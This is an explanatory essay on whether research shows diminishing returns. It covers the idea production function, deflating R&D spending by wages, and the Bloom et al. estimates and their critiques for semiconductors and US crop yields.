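# Linear Returns on Exponential Investment: Whether the Pattern Holds Across Technologies, and How Diminishing Returns Are Measured

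## What the claim means and how diminishing returns are measured

Diminishing returns set in when each extra unit of input adds less output than the one before. In the textbook case, a farmer keeps spreading fertiliser on one field, and the first bag raises the harvest a good deal while the tenth hardly raises it at all. Economists also use the phrase for a pattern that appears over decades across whole fields of research. Chip makers and seed breeders, for instance, have multiplied their research spending many times over, while chips and crops have kept improving at much the same pace. This pattern is often called "linear returns on exponential investment".

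The best-known figure comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Most later writers use or criticize the measure from this paper.

The phrase "linear returns on exponential investment" covers two claims that people often confuse. Under logarithmic returns, output rises by a constant amount each time input multiplies by a given factor. Under power-law returns, output rises by a constant percentage, but sustaining that growth takes ever more input.

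### Linear, exponential and logarithmic growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, like a jar that receives 100 coins a year, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage, like a bank balance at a fixed interest rate. A quantity that starts at x₀ and grows at a continuous rate g reaches x₀·e^(gt) after t years, where e is about 2.718. It doubles every ln(2)/g years, or roughly 0.69/g, which is a little under 12 years at 6 percent a year and about 35 years at 2 percent.

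Logarithmic growth is the inverse of exponential growth. The base-ten logarithms of 10, 100 and 1,000 are 1, 2 and 3, so a result that follows the logarithm of its input rises by the same amount each time the input grows tenfold. Going from 10 units of input to 100 takes 90 more units, and the next equal gain takes 900 more. The natural logarithm, ln, uses base e and equals the base-ten logarithm multiplied by about 2.3.

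Now let x stand for input and y for output. Logarithmic returns have the form

y = a + b·ln(x)

and power-law returns have the form

y = x^k

give or take a constant multiplier. Suppose that input grows exponentially, x = x₀·e^(gt). Putting this into the logarithmic formula gives

y = a + b·ln(x₀) + b·g·t

which is a straight line over time with slope b·g, because the logarithm undoes the exponential. Putting it into the power-law formula gives

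y = x₀^k · e^(k·g·t)

which is another exponential, with growth rate k·g. If k is below 1, output grows more slowly than input; if k is above 1, it grows faster. With k equal to one third, input growth of 6 percent a year produces output growth of 2 percent.

The phrase "linear returns on exponential investment" is literally true only of logarithmic returns. The difference between logarithmic and power-law returns matters most in the long run. If a field's first thousandfold increase in input raises output from 1 to 10, the next raises it to 100 if returns follow a power law and to 19 if they are logarithmic.

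Exponential and linear growth are hard to tell apart over short periods. A quantity that grows 2 percent a year is 22 percent larger after a decade, while one that follows a straight line with the same starting slope is 20 percent larger. Ordinary noise in the data easily hides a difference of that size.

### How the choice of unit can decide the verdict

Take the logarithm of an exponential series, and the curve becomes a straight line:

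ln(A) = ln(A₀) + g·t

A chart with a logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal multiples, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are the same distance apart. On such an axis, the number of transistors on a chip climbs in a nearly straight line from 1971, which looks like steady progress. On an ordinary axis, the same numbers look flat for decades and then rise steeply. Both charts are accurate, but comparing progress with effort can be confusing because yearly progress appears as percentage growth on the first chart and as the number of transistors added on the second.

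*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) makes this point with the chip data. If one idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, steady percentage growth from 18 times as many researchers means that each researcher has become 18 times less productive. If one idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the yearly gain had grown more than a millionfold by 2014, so each researcher had become 64,197 times more productive. Transistor counts alone cannot distinguish between these assumptions, because a constant flow of percentage ideas and an exponentially growing flow of fixed-size ideas produce the same curve.

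Their invented wheat example shows how the result depends on the unit of measurement. A field yields 100 bushels an acre in 1970, and its yield grows by 3 percent a year. By 2010 the growth rate has fallen to 2 percent, while the number of wheat researchers has stayed the same, so research productivity has fallen by a third when measured in percentages. But the yield is much higher by 2010, so 2 percent growth adds 5.4 bushels an acre a year, compared with 3 in 1970, and research productivity measured in bushels has risen by 80 percent.

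### The idea production function

Growth economists settled on percentages, for reasons that go back to a model the economist Paul Romer published in 1990. In that model and its close relatives, research drives growth through a very simple equation, an idea production function:

growth rate of A = α·S

Here A is the level of a technology (bushels per acre, transistors per chip, or the productivity of a whole economy), S is the number of researchers, and α is a constant. If the number of researchers stays constant, so does the percentage growth rate of A, and doubling the number of researchers doubles that rate.

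Rearranging the equation gives the standard measure of diminishing returns:

research productivity = growth rate of A / S

If Romer's equation holds, this ratio always equals α, and a constant research effort can sustain constant percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues test this as their null hypothesis. They collect a series for A and a series for S, compute the ratio for each decade and check whether it drifts.

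Doubts about the hypothesis are older than their paper. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that it conflicted with the record of the industrial countries, where research had expanded without a matching rise in growth. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, explained that if population grows exponentially and a constant share of it does research, a Romer-type model predicts that the growth rate of income per person will itself grow exponentially, which has not happened in any country's twentieth-century statistics.

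Jones's repair was to let the existing stock of knowledge affect how hard the next discovery is. In the notation of Bloom and colleagues:

growth rate of A = α·A^(−β)·S

The new parameter β sets how fast research productivity, now α·A^(−β), falls as the technology improves. If β is 0, the equation reduces to Romer's. If β is 1, research productivity halves each time A doubles. Jones used φ = 1 − β instead of β, and pointed out that Romer's case requires φ to have the very particular value of exactly 1.

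The long-run result follows in two steps. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, the product A^(−β)·S has to stay constant. The term A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β·g_A, where g_A is the growth rate of the technology, and S grows at the rate g_S, so the two cancel only if β·g_A = g_S. Hence

g_A = g_S / β

Steady progress therefore needs steadily growing effort. If a government permanently raises the share of people in research, technology grows faster for a while and reaches a higher level than it otherwise would have, but its growth rate does not permanently increase.

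*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same function to AI research and considers what happens when effort stays fixed. If β is positive, growth dies out; if β is zero, growth stays exponential; and if β is negative, each advance makes the next one easier, so growth speeds up without added effort. Economists have long replied to Jones that Romer's equation could still hold if the number of products grows along with the number of researchers. Each product would then keep a constant team and constant research productivity, even though the national totals showed a decline. Those totals cannot rule this out, so Bloom and colleagues studied single crops, diseases and firms, where the equation can be tested on one technology and the people who work on it.

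### Why research spending is divided by wages

Firms and agencies usually report R&D spending, which also covers machines and materials, rather than the number of people working on a technology. Bloom and colleagues convert this spending into "research effort" by dividing each year's total by that year's wage for skilled workers, measured as the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. Research effort is therefore the number of researchers the money could hire. As the OECD notes, it is not an actual count of scientists.

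Correcting research spending only for inflation can make research productivity appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 people in 1980 and 100 equally able people in 2010, and real wages double over that time, so its inflation-adjusted budget doubles too. If the laboratory's field still improves at the same percentage rate, an analyst who uses that budget to measure input would conclude that research productivity has halved, even though the same number of people get the same result.

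The algebra behind this is short. Suppose that new technology each year is proportional to real research spending R, so that the yearly change in A equals α·R. Divide both sides by A, then multiply and divide by the wage w:

growth rate of A = (α·w/A) × (R/w)

In the standard growth model, wages (w) rise in step with technology (A), so w/A is constant in the long run. Dividing research spending (R) by the wage gives a number of people. Dividing growth by R alone gives a ratio that falls merely because A has risen, even if Romer was right.

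Dividing research spending by wages also corrects for talent, to the extent that pay tracks ability. If firms hire the best people first and pay later recruits less, the later recruits count for less in R/w. Guzey and colleagues object that pay scales are compressed, so weaker researchers earn nearly as much as strong ones and the measure overstates the growth of effort. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the typical college graduate may have become less exceptional as degrees became more common, which would make their wage series rise too slowly and their effort series too fast. They got similar results when they used GDP per person instead of wages.

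In at least one case the choice of deflator hardly matters, because the field used far more input than before either way. The blog Nintil looked at the chip manufacturer TSMC and a group of equipment suppliers, whose research spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015. Dividing that spending by wages gives an 8.1-fold rise in effort. Correcting it instead for the period's 55.5 percent consumer-price inflation gives a roughly tenfold rise. (Nintil's own figure is 8.33, but it uses a price factor of 1.8, which does not match the inflation rate the blog quotes.)

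### An invented example

If a field's research effort grows 6 percent a year and its output grows 2 percent a year, both for a long time, then g_A = g_S/β implies that β is 6/2 = 3.

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort. The growth rate stays at 2 percent while effort rises 6 percent a year, so research productivity falls 6 percent a year and halves about every 12 years. A β of 3 also means that each doubling of output takes 2³ = 8 times the effort.

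The last column of the table assumes instead that funders hold effort at its starting level. Solving the equation for constant S gives A = (1 + 0.06·t)^(1/3).

| Year | Research effort | Output | Research productivity | Output with effort frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 1.27 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 24 | 4.2 | 1.62 | 0.24 | 1.35 |
| 35 | 8.2 | 2.01 | 0.12 | 1.46 |

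A field that holds its research effort constant still makes progress. After 35 years its output is still growing, at about 0.65 percent a year instead of 2, and it has spent much less money than it would have if effort had kept growing. A fall in research productivity by a factor of eight does not mean that research has nearly stopped working.

Research productivity can also fall quickly when β is low. If a second field has the same 6 percent annual growth in effort but its output grows 30 percent a year, its research productivity also halves every 12 years. Yet its β is only 0.2, and a doubling of output takes 15 percent more effort. Such a field attracts investment because its returns are high, and the growth in investment lowers its research productivity.

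### Duplication and the returns to research

One more parameter completes the standard function. Ten teams that race toward the same result may produce little more than five would, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". To allow for it, they raise effort to a power λ:

growth rate of A = α·A^(−β)·S^λ

Doubling the number of researchers immediately doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is one half. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results, partly because the wage adjustment already discounts weaker recruits and partly because there is no consensus on the right value. A lower λ shrinks the measured decline in research productivity, but productivity still falls even when the growth rate of effort is halved, which they regard as an extreme correction.

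The steady-state result becomes g_A = (λ/β)·g_S. The fraction λ/β is called the returns to research, written r, and is the percentage growth in output that comes from 1 percent growth in effort. In the invented example, r is one third.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to estimate r. The quickest is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort. This works when both have grown exponentially for long enough to reach a steady state, and the paper describes it as suitable for order-of-magnitude estimates. It can mislead when λ is small. It also gives only the ratio λ/β, not the two parameters separately. A field with λ = 1 and β = 3 has the same r as one with λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5, and the two look identical in steady growth. They differ only when effort suddenly jumps or stalls, because the field with the higher λ responds more sharply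 at first. Telling them apart takes at least four observations of A, and usually many more because real data are noisy.

If effort grows exponentially for long enough, the solution of the equation approaches A = constant × S^r, which is power-law returns with k equal to r.

A change of variable in the same equation gives logarithmic returns. Erdil and colleagues advise choosing A so that exponentially growing input eventually produces exponentially growing A. For a given measure of progress X, the right choice of A may be X, ln(X), or e^X. If X rises linearly while effort grows exponentially, setting A = e^X makes the equation fit. Then X = r·ln(S) + constant, which is the logarithmic formula with b = r.

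The drawback of this flexibility is that when A is e^X, the value of r depends on the units of X. Measuring life expectancy in months instead of years makes r 12 times as large, with no change in medicine. Power-law returns don't have this problem, because a 2 percent rise in yield is 2 percent whether yield is measured in bushels or tonnes. This is why Bloom and colleagues report β for crops and chips but not for their health cases. Ranking fields by β or r makes sense only when their output is measured in proportions.

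### What the ratio tests, and the objections to it

Bloom and colleagues admit that their title is less precise than their test, and write that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be more accurate. Measuring progress in percentages suits that narrower question, which is about percentage growth. When Guzey and colleagues sent them the criticism about units, Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit and that living standards have grown exponentially for more than a century. They added that any field with only linear progress strengthens their case, because if linear growth takes exponentially rising effort, exponential growth takes even more.

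The reply succeeds on the narrow question, but it does not justify comparisons across fields, where Guzey and colleagues have the stronger argument. The measure of new ideas is percentage growth for chips and crops, but years of life gained for health, because life expectancy has tended to rise linearly rather than exponentially. If the analyst picks whichever unit makes past progress look constant, the numerator of the ratio hardly changes, and the result depends almost entirely on how much research effort has grown.

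Scott Alexander's *Is Science Slowing Down?* also challenges the null hypothesis itself, arguing that we should expect constant progress from exponentially rising input by default, and that the opposite is nearly inconceivable. For example, one man discovered phosphorus using urine, while element 117 took an international team and a custom-made isotope. On this view, a falling ratio is no sign that science has gone wrong. This is a fair warning about interpretation, but the test is still useful, because much of growth economics was built on Romer's equation, and a ratio that falls in field after field is strong evidence against it.

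The ratio also has a timing problem. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that it compares this year's growth with this year's researchers, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that produces gains over many years and then wears out. When research effort is rising fast, the ratio compares today's large workforce with gains that a smaller workforce produced earlier, which makes research productivity look lower than it was. If effort grows at a constant rate, a fixed delay lowers the ratio by the same factor every year, so the delay distorts the trend only when the growth rate of effort changes.

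Estimates of diminishing returns also depend on whose effort is counted. Erdil and colleagues note that the input for a chess program could be the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who writes game-playing software, and that in a young field the narrow count grows much faster than the broad one. Bloom and colleagues had hoped to include the falling price of light, for which good long-run data exist, but they could not construct a series covering all the research behind it, which runs from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs to LEDs. They reported only cases with traceable inputs, so their cases are not a random sample of technologies.

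### Other ways to measure

Several other methods avoid the idea production function altogether.

- Cost per unit of outcome puts total spending over a count of results, such as new drugs approved or years of life gained. It is easy to explain, but it mixes the difficulty of discovery with prices, regulation and everything else that affects a bill.
- Controlled scaling experiments vary the input on purpose. A laboratory trains the same kind of AI model with ten or a hundred times the computing power and records how far its error falls, which isolates the return to input while knowledge stands still.
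- Experience curves plot the cost of a unit, such as a solar panel, against the total number ever produced. Cost often falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of that total, and nobody has to measure research at all.
- Patent counts set the number of patents against research spending, as a more direct count of inventions.

Patents can give a very different answer from the research productivity ratio. Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) found that the average American firm's ratio of patents to R&D spending was about 50 percent higher than in 1977, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*. The estimate is too noisy to prove a rise, but it shows no sign of a steep fall. One explanation for the difference is that output depends on adoption as well as invention. If farmers never buy a better seed, it raises no yields and appears as failed research in the research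 productivity ratio. The patent ratio can also mislead, because a change in patent law can change the number of patents even if inventors do nothing differently.

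## Semiconductors and Moore's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the interval to two years, the version now called Moore's law. Nothing in physics requires this rate, but chip makers adopted it as a target and organised their research to meet it. Chips are therefore a good case for studying how much research a steady rate of improvement takes.

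A doubling every two years is a continuous growth rate of 35 percent a year, or 41 percent compounded annually. Bloom and colleagues use the 35 percent figure as the output of chip research for every year from 1971 to 2014, based on the nearly straight line that transistor counts form on a logarithmic chart. Output is therefore constant by assumption, and the whole trend in research productivity comes from changes in research input. They defend this assumption by arguing that if Moore's law has slowed, research productivity has fallen even further than they report.

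The Moore's law series is also called chip density, although it counts transistors per chip, and chips have grown. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres. Its largest server chip of 2014 had about 5.6 billion on roughly 660. The count rose 2.4 million-fold, in line with Moore's law, but transistors per square millimetre rose only about 44,000-fold. That is 25 percent a year, compounded continuously, or a doubling every 2.8 years.

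### Counting the researchers

For the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues built the input series from the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 chip equipment makers worldwide, including Intel, Fairchild, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung. Most of the figures come from Compustat, a database of company accounts, and annual reports fill the gaps for a few firms such as Siemens.

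IBM and Toshiba made many products besides chips, so counting all their R&D would greatly overstate spending on semiconductor research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) explain in the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that they multiplied each company's R&D by the share of its patents in H01L, the patent class for semiconductor devices, after smoothing that share over time.

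Their "broad" count applies this weighting only to conglomerates and includes all spending by specialised chip firms. Their "narrow" count applies it to every company. The choice matters a great deal for Intel, because 75 percent of its patents were in the semiconductor class in 1970 but only 8 percent in 2010, so the narrow count drops most of its recent research. The narrow count also assumes that a patent costs about the same in every line of work. If a semiconductor patent costs more than a software patent, which seems likely given the price of the equipment, the narrow count understates how much effort has grown.

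The last step is to divide each year's total by the wage of skilled workers. The calculation uses the American wage series even for money spent in Taiwan, Korea or Europe, a weakness that Nintil mentions but does not resolve.

### An 18-fold rise in effort

In the headline estimate, research effort grew 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, or 6.8 percent a year. Because output growth held steady at 35 percent a year, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. If Romer's equation held, an 18-fold increase in researchers would have raised the growth rate 18-fold, and by 2014 the number of transistors on a chip would have been multiplying about 500-fold a year.

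The gain in output over the same period was much larger than the rise in effort. The 43 years from 1971 to 2014 hold 21.5 doublings, and 2^21.5 is about 3 million. To turn an 18-fold rise into a 3-million-fold one, the exponent has to be

ln(3,000,000) / ln(18) = 14.9 / 2.9 ≈ 5.2

so the transistor count rose as roughly the fifth power of yearly research effort. Each doubling of the count took about 14 percent more effort than the doubling before it. These are power-law returns with an exponent far above 1.

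Bloom and colleagues repeated the estimate using several other rules for counting R&D. The last column of the table gives the result of the same division of logarithms for each rule.

| R&D counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in research productivity | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.2 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| Narrow, conglomerates at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.2 |
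| Broad, conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.5 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.5 |

The Intel row is a poor estimate for the industry. Intel was three years old in 1971 and accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's R&D that year, so most of the 347-fold rise reflects its growth from a start-up into a very large company. The half-weight rows halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms, such as Micron, that concentrate on memory or on chips for televisions and cars. This raises the narrow estimate from 8 to 11, which means these firms made up a larger share of the total in 1971 than in 2014.

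The choice of wage series affects the result less. Letting wages grow one percentage point a year faster, as a rough allowance for the changing quality of graduates, reduces the yearly fall in research productivity from 6.8 to 5.8 percent. Dividing by GDP per person reduces it to 5.6 percent. Over 43 years, these rates produce a 12-fold and an 11-fold fall, instead of an 18-fold one. Duplicated work matters about as much. If λ is three quarters, a value Bloom and colleagues also try, the 18-fold fall shrinks to about 9-fold.

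### Why β is so low

Research productivity fell 7 percent a year for chips and about 5 percent a year for the American economy as a whole. Yet β, the yearly fall divided by the growth rate, is lower for chips than for any other case in the study. It is 7/35, or 0.2, for chips and more than 3 for the whole economy.

Research productivity in chips fell quickly because research effort grew quickly. If effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the formula with a β of 0.2 implies that the transistor count would have been about 1,000 times higher by 2014 and still growing at roughly 9 percent a year. The industry actually did about six times as much research in total over those years, and the count ended up 3 million times higher. An investor who knew both figures would have wanted the extra research, even though each researcher was adding a smaller percentage every year.

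Bloom and colleagues suggest that investment continued because chips are useful in nearly everything, so demand for better ones grew fast enough to offset the declining productivity. They call this explanation plausible but do not test it.

The low β also makes the 18-fold figure somewhat less surprising. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper from a Washington research group, criticizes the researchers for treating exponential growth as the natural baseline. It puts the increase in chip density at 32 million times, and argues that it isn't odd to need 25 times as many researchers to go from 32 million to 64 million as to go from one to two. Both numbers are higher than the published ones, but the objection doesn't depend on them. Like Scott Alexander's, it concerns what to expect of research and doesn't undermine the measurements.

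### Objections to the estimate

Research outside chip firms, in fields such as optics and materials science, can also improve chips, but the series leaves out that spending. Bloom and colleagues answer that such spillovers would make research productivity look higher, since chips would improve without any spending by chip firms. This is right if outside help stayed constant or grew in proportion to the industry's own research. If outside science contributed much more per chip researcher in the 1970s than in the 2010s, then some of the measured fall in research productivity comes from the decline in that help.

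Missing early research would be a more damaging error, because the starting point would be too low and the rise too steep. To guard against this, Bloom and colleagues included firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Military and space contracts also paid for much of early American chip research, and company accounts may miss part of it. But to erase the result, true effort in 1971 would need to have been 18 times the recorded figure, or 8 times on the narrow count.

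Guzey and colleagues try to reach that size by combining several errors:

- Counting only semiconductor research brings the 18-fold rise down to 8-fold, which is the narrow estimate.
- Semiconductors have found other uses since the 1970s, such as solar cells and sensors. If half of today's semiconductor research goes to these, the rise is 4-fold.
- If the typical chip researcher slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability as talent moved into software, each might produce a quarter as many ideas, and the rise disappears.
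- If the firms became twice as slow with age and bureaucracy, effective effort has halved.

They present this as a hypothetical exercise and say that they do not believe effort stayed constant. Only the step from 18 to 8 comes from data. The numbers in the talent step are borrowed from a study of mathematically gifted young people, and the step assumes that wages did not reflect the loss. The point about bureaucracy differs because a slow-moving firm still pays its researchers. If bureaucracy halves what they achieve, research productivity really has fallen, and the exercise gives a reason why. This does bear on whether ideas are harder to find, which is a separate question from whether progress costs more.

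Nintil also suggests that Intel, which spends far more than anyone else in the data, may have become worse at research. Intel's R&D spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD's rose 2.4-fold. From 2016 to 2020, AMD's processors improved about 6-fold on a common speed test, against 1.5-fold for Intel's. However, AMD was catching up with knowledge that Intel had already paid for, and it outsources its manufacturing to TSMC. Even without Intel, productivity is not constant. Nintil's estimate of effort for TSMC and the equipment makers rose 8-fold in only 20 years, and ten doublings in that time imply an exponent of 3.3, lower than in the headline estimate.

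Much chip research aims at goals other than packing in more transistors, such as lower power use. Counting all research spending but only the gains in transistor density would therefore make research look less productive than it is. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the economist Matt Clancy calculates that for research to have been as productive in 2015 as in 1970, the share devoted to density would have to have fallen from 100 percent to about 5 percent. Clancy accepts that the share has probably fallen but finds a drop that large hard to believe.

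The online appendix has a more direct check, which replaces transistor counts with the total factor productivity of the American semiconductor industry, the part of its output that labour and capital do not account for. Bloom and colleagues smoothed the growth rate and lagged R&D by five years to allow for some delay between research and results. Under the two alternative wage series, research productivity falls by 4.4 to 4.6 percent a year between 1975 and 2011, with a β of 0.3. Chip prices suggest less even progress than the transistor count, which shows the same rate of progress in every decade. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018), the American trade body, the price of chips of constant quality fell by more than half every year at the fastest point in the 1990s, so a price series would put the best years of chip research in that decade.

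### Since 2014

Chips kept getting denser after the end of the Bloom data. Nvidia's GTX 980 graphics processor of 2014 had 5.2 billion transistors on 398 square millimetres, and its RTX 5090 of January 2025 has 92 billion on 750. The number of transistors per square millimetre rose 9.4-fold in a little over ten years, doubling every 3.2 years. That is growth of about 22 percent a year, compared with 25 percent a year from 1971 to 2014. Doubling every two years would have given a 36-fold gain, but Moore's law was never that fast when measured by area.

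The latest steps are much smaller. Manufacturers advance in generations, or nodes, with names like "2-nanometre" that no longer match any dimension on the chip. TSMC says its 2-nanometre generation, which entered volume production in late 2025, is about 15 percent denser than its 3-nanometre one. The next generation, A14, should add a little over 20 percent in 2028. Together the two steps increase density by about 6 percent a year. *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* (Schilling, 2026) reports that TSMC nevertheless presents A14 as a full generation, a term that once meant roughly twice the density.

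Progress has slowed because each generation brings a smaller gain, not because of delays. In July 2026 TSMC's A14 process was further along than its 2-nanometre process had been at the same stage of development, according to *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026). The Belgian research centre imec still expects generations down to 0.3 nanometres by 2038, according to *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026). Under this plan, from the 0.7-nanometre generation on, manufacturers would stack the two kinds of transistor that a logic gate needs one on top of the other. Density would then depend more on shrinking the cell, the standard block of transistors that makes up a gate, and less on shrinking individual transistors.

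Research spending has continued to climb. Between 2014 and 2024, annual R&D spending rose from about $1.9 billion to $6.4 billion at TSMC, from $11.5 billion to $16.5 billion at Intel, and from $1.4 billion to $12.9 billion at Nvidia. Their combined spending in 2024 was 2.4 times its 2014 level. Skilled wages rose by perhaps 40 percent over the decade, so these firms' research effort, measured as spending adjusted for wages, grew by something like 5 percent a year. This is only a rough guide to the industry, since Nvidia grew so fast and spends much of its budget on software.

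With a β of 0.2, effort growth of 5 percent would produce density growth of 25 percent, which is close to what Nvidia's chips achieved up to 2025. That β is inconsistent with density growth of 6 percent. If TSMC's recent steps are typical of the next decade, β will be nearer to 1, and 0.2 will describe a favourable period in the technology's history. Counting density alone probably exaggerates the slowdown, because TSMC also expects A14 to cut power use by up to 30 percent at the same speed, and customers who run large data centres care about power use at least as much as density.

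Cost per transistor has probably stopped falling at the leading edge. It equals the cost of processing an area of silicon divided by the number of transistors on that area, so it falls only while density grows faster than processing costs. TSMC does not publish its prices, but estimates in the trade press put a 3-nanometre wafer (the disc from which manufacturers cut chips) at about $20,000 and a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000. If those are right, a customer pays 50 percent more for 15 percent more transistors, so each transistor costs 30 percent more than at 3 nanometres.

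Factory costs account for a good part of the price. Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, is the observation that the cost of a leading-edge chip factory doubles about every four years. Chipmakers could easily absorb this while transistor counts doubled every two years, because a factory that cost twice as much made chips with four times as many transistors. At 6 percent a year, density grows by only about a quarter in the same four years.

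In 2020 TSMC announced a single factory in Arizona for $12 billion. By March 2025 the plan had grown to six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, for $165 billion. TSMC's capital spending worldwide rose from $9.5 billion in 2014 to about $41 billion in 2025. Bloom and colleagues do not count this kind of spending in their measure of research effort, because building a factory is not R&D. But it has reduced the number of companies at the leading edge. More than twenty made leading-edge logic chips around 2000, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still do so in volume.

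## Crop yields

Crop yields, the harvest per acre, have grown by roughly the same number of bushels each year, so their percentage growth has slowed. Chip makers, by contrast, improved chips at a steady percentage rate for decades. American farmers measure yields in pounds for cotton and in bushels for grain (a bushel is about 25 kilograms of corn, or 27 of soybeans or wheat).

Bloom and colleagues studied corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, partly because there are good records of both their yields and the research spending on them. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5 percent a year. Corn improved most. In *Yield Increases of Grains and Major Crops in the United States*, Schnitkey, Paulson and Zulauf (2026) put the 2025 corn yield at 8.3 times the 1930–33 average, compared with 4.0 times for wheat. They credit hybrid seed, which is fairly easy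 to produce in corn, and the genetically engineered varieties that reached farmers in the mid-1990s.

### A straight line in bushels

The table shows averages of the yearly corn yields published by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Averaging removes most of the effect of weather. The last row includes USDA's November forecast for the 2026 harvest, which DTN's *USDA Lowers Corn Yield to 179.6 BPA* (2026) reports as 179.6 bushels an acre.

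| Period | Average corn yield (bushels per acre) | Gain per year since previous period (bushels) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 71 | – | – |
| 1970s | 90 | 1.9 | 2.4% |
| 1980s | 106 | 1.6 | 1.7% |
| 1990s | 123 | 1.7 | 1.5% |
| 2000s | 147 | 2.4 | 1.8% |
| 2010s | 162 | 1.4 | 0.9% |
| 2020–2026 | 178 | 1.9 | 1.1% |

The yearly gain in bushels shows no trend, while the growth rate has more than halved. When the yield rises by the same number of bushels each year, its growth rate must fall, because the gain is a smaller share of a larger yield. For corn the gain is about 1.8 bushels a year, which was 2.5 percent of the average yield in the 1960s and is 1 percent of today's. The growth rate has also fallen in Iowa, where the trend has risen 2.35 bushels a year since 1996 and the 2025 yield was about 216, according to Iowa Farm Bureau's *USDA Releases Delayed November WASDE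 after Skipping October Report* (2025). On a straight line through those figures, growth was 1.6 percent a year in 1996 and is 1.1 percent now.

Yields of other crops have risen less steadily. Soybeans averaged 44.3 bushels per acre in 2011–2015, 50.0 in 2016–2020 and 51.1 in 2021–2025, based on USDA's yearly figures (2026). Schnitkey and colleagues note that cotton yields have not grown since 2010. In November, USDA forecast a 2026 cotton yield of 775 pounds per acre, 77 below the year before, according to Southeast AgNET's *USDA Releases Average Production Numbers* (2026). Winter wheat, the larger part of the American wheat crop, yielded 54.9 bushels per acre in 2025, but USDA's *Crop Production* (2026) forecast only 46.8 for 2026.

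Because weather affects yields, one harvest is weak evidence of the trend. Bad weather also cuts yields by more than good weather raises them. Bloom and colleagues therefore smooth the yields and compare each year's research with yield growth over the next five years.

### What counts as crop research

Bloom and colleagues use two definitions of research effort. The narrow one covers only research on seed efficiency, meaning cross-breeding and genetic engineering. The broad one adds research on crop protection, including weedkillers and pesticides. Both combine public and private spending in the United States and divide it by the wage of skilled workers. Neither includes research on farm machinery or management.

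Under the narrow definition, effort rose about 23-fold for corn and soybeans between 1969 and 2009, doubling every nine years. The table gives the results for all four crops. Its second column is the change in research productivity divided by the change in effort, and is the same under both definitions apart from rounding.

| Crop | Growth rate of yield, 1969–2009 | Effort, seeds only | Research productivity, seeds only | Effort, with crop protection | Research productivity, with crop protection |
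|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | fell 2.3-fold | up 23.0-fold | fell 52.2-fold (−9.9% a year) | up 5.3-fold | fell 12.0-fold (−6.2% a year) |
| Soybeans | rose 1.3-fold | up 23.4-fold | fell 18.7-fold (−7.3% a year) | up 7.3-fold | fell 5.8-fold (−4.4% a year) |
| Cotton | rose 2.8-fold | up 10.6-fold | fell 3.8-fold (−3.4% a year) | up 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold (+1.3% a year) |
| Wheat | fell 1.9-fold | up 6.1-fold | fell 11.7-fold (−6.1% a year) | up 2.0-fold | fell 3.8-fold (−3.3% a year) |

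Including crop protection research makes the fall in research productivity four times smaller for corn and turns it into a rise for cotton, because seed research started from a small base. For combined research on corn to rise 5.3-fold, seed research must have been about a fifth of the total in 1969 if crop protection research did not grow, and a smaller share if it did.

The starting figures are also uncertain, because Bloom and colleagues had to use several older studies to work out how private spending was divided among crops. An error in a small starting figure greatly changes the multiple.

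The broad definition better matches yields on real farms, which depend on pesticides as well as seed, while the narrow one suits questions about plant breeding alone. Under either definition, cotton is weak evidence for constant research productivity, because the series starts from an unusually low growth rate, after yields had barely grown in the 1960s and 1970s, and ends just before they stalled again.

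Dividing the average yearly fall in research productivity by the 1.5 percent growth in yields gives a β of about 4.5 on the narrow definition and about 2 on the broad one, compared with 0.2 for chips.

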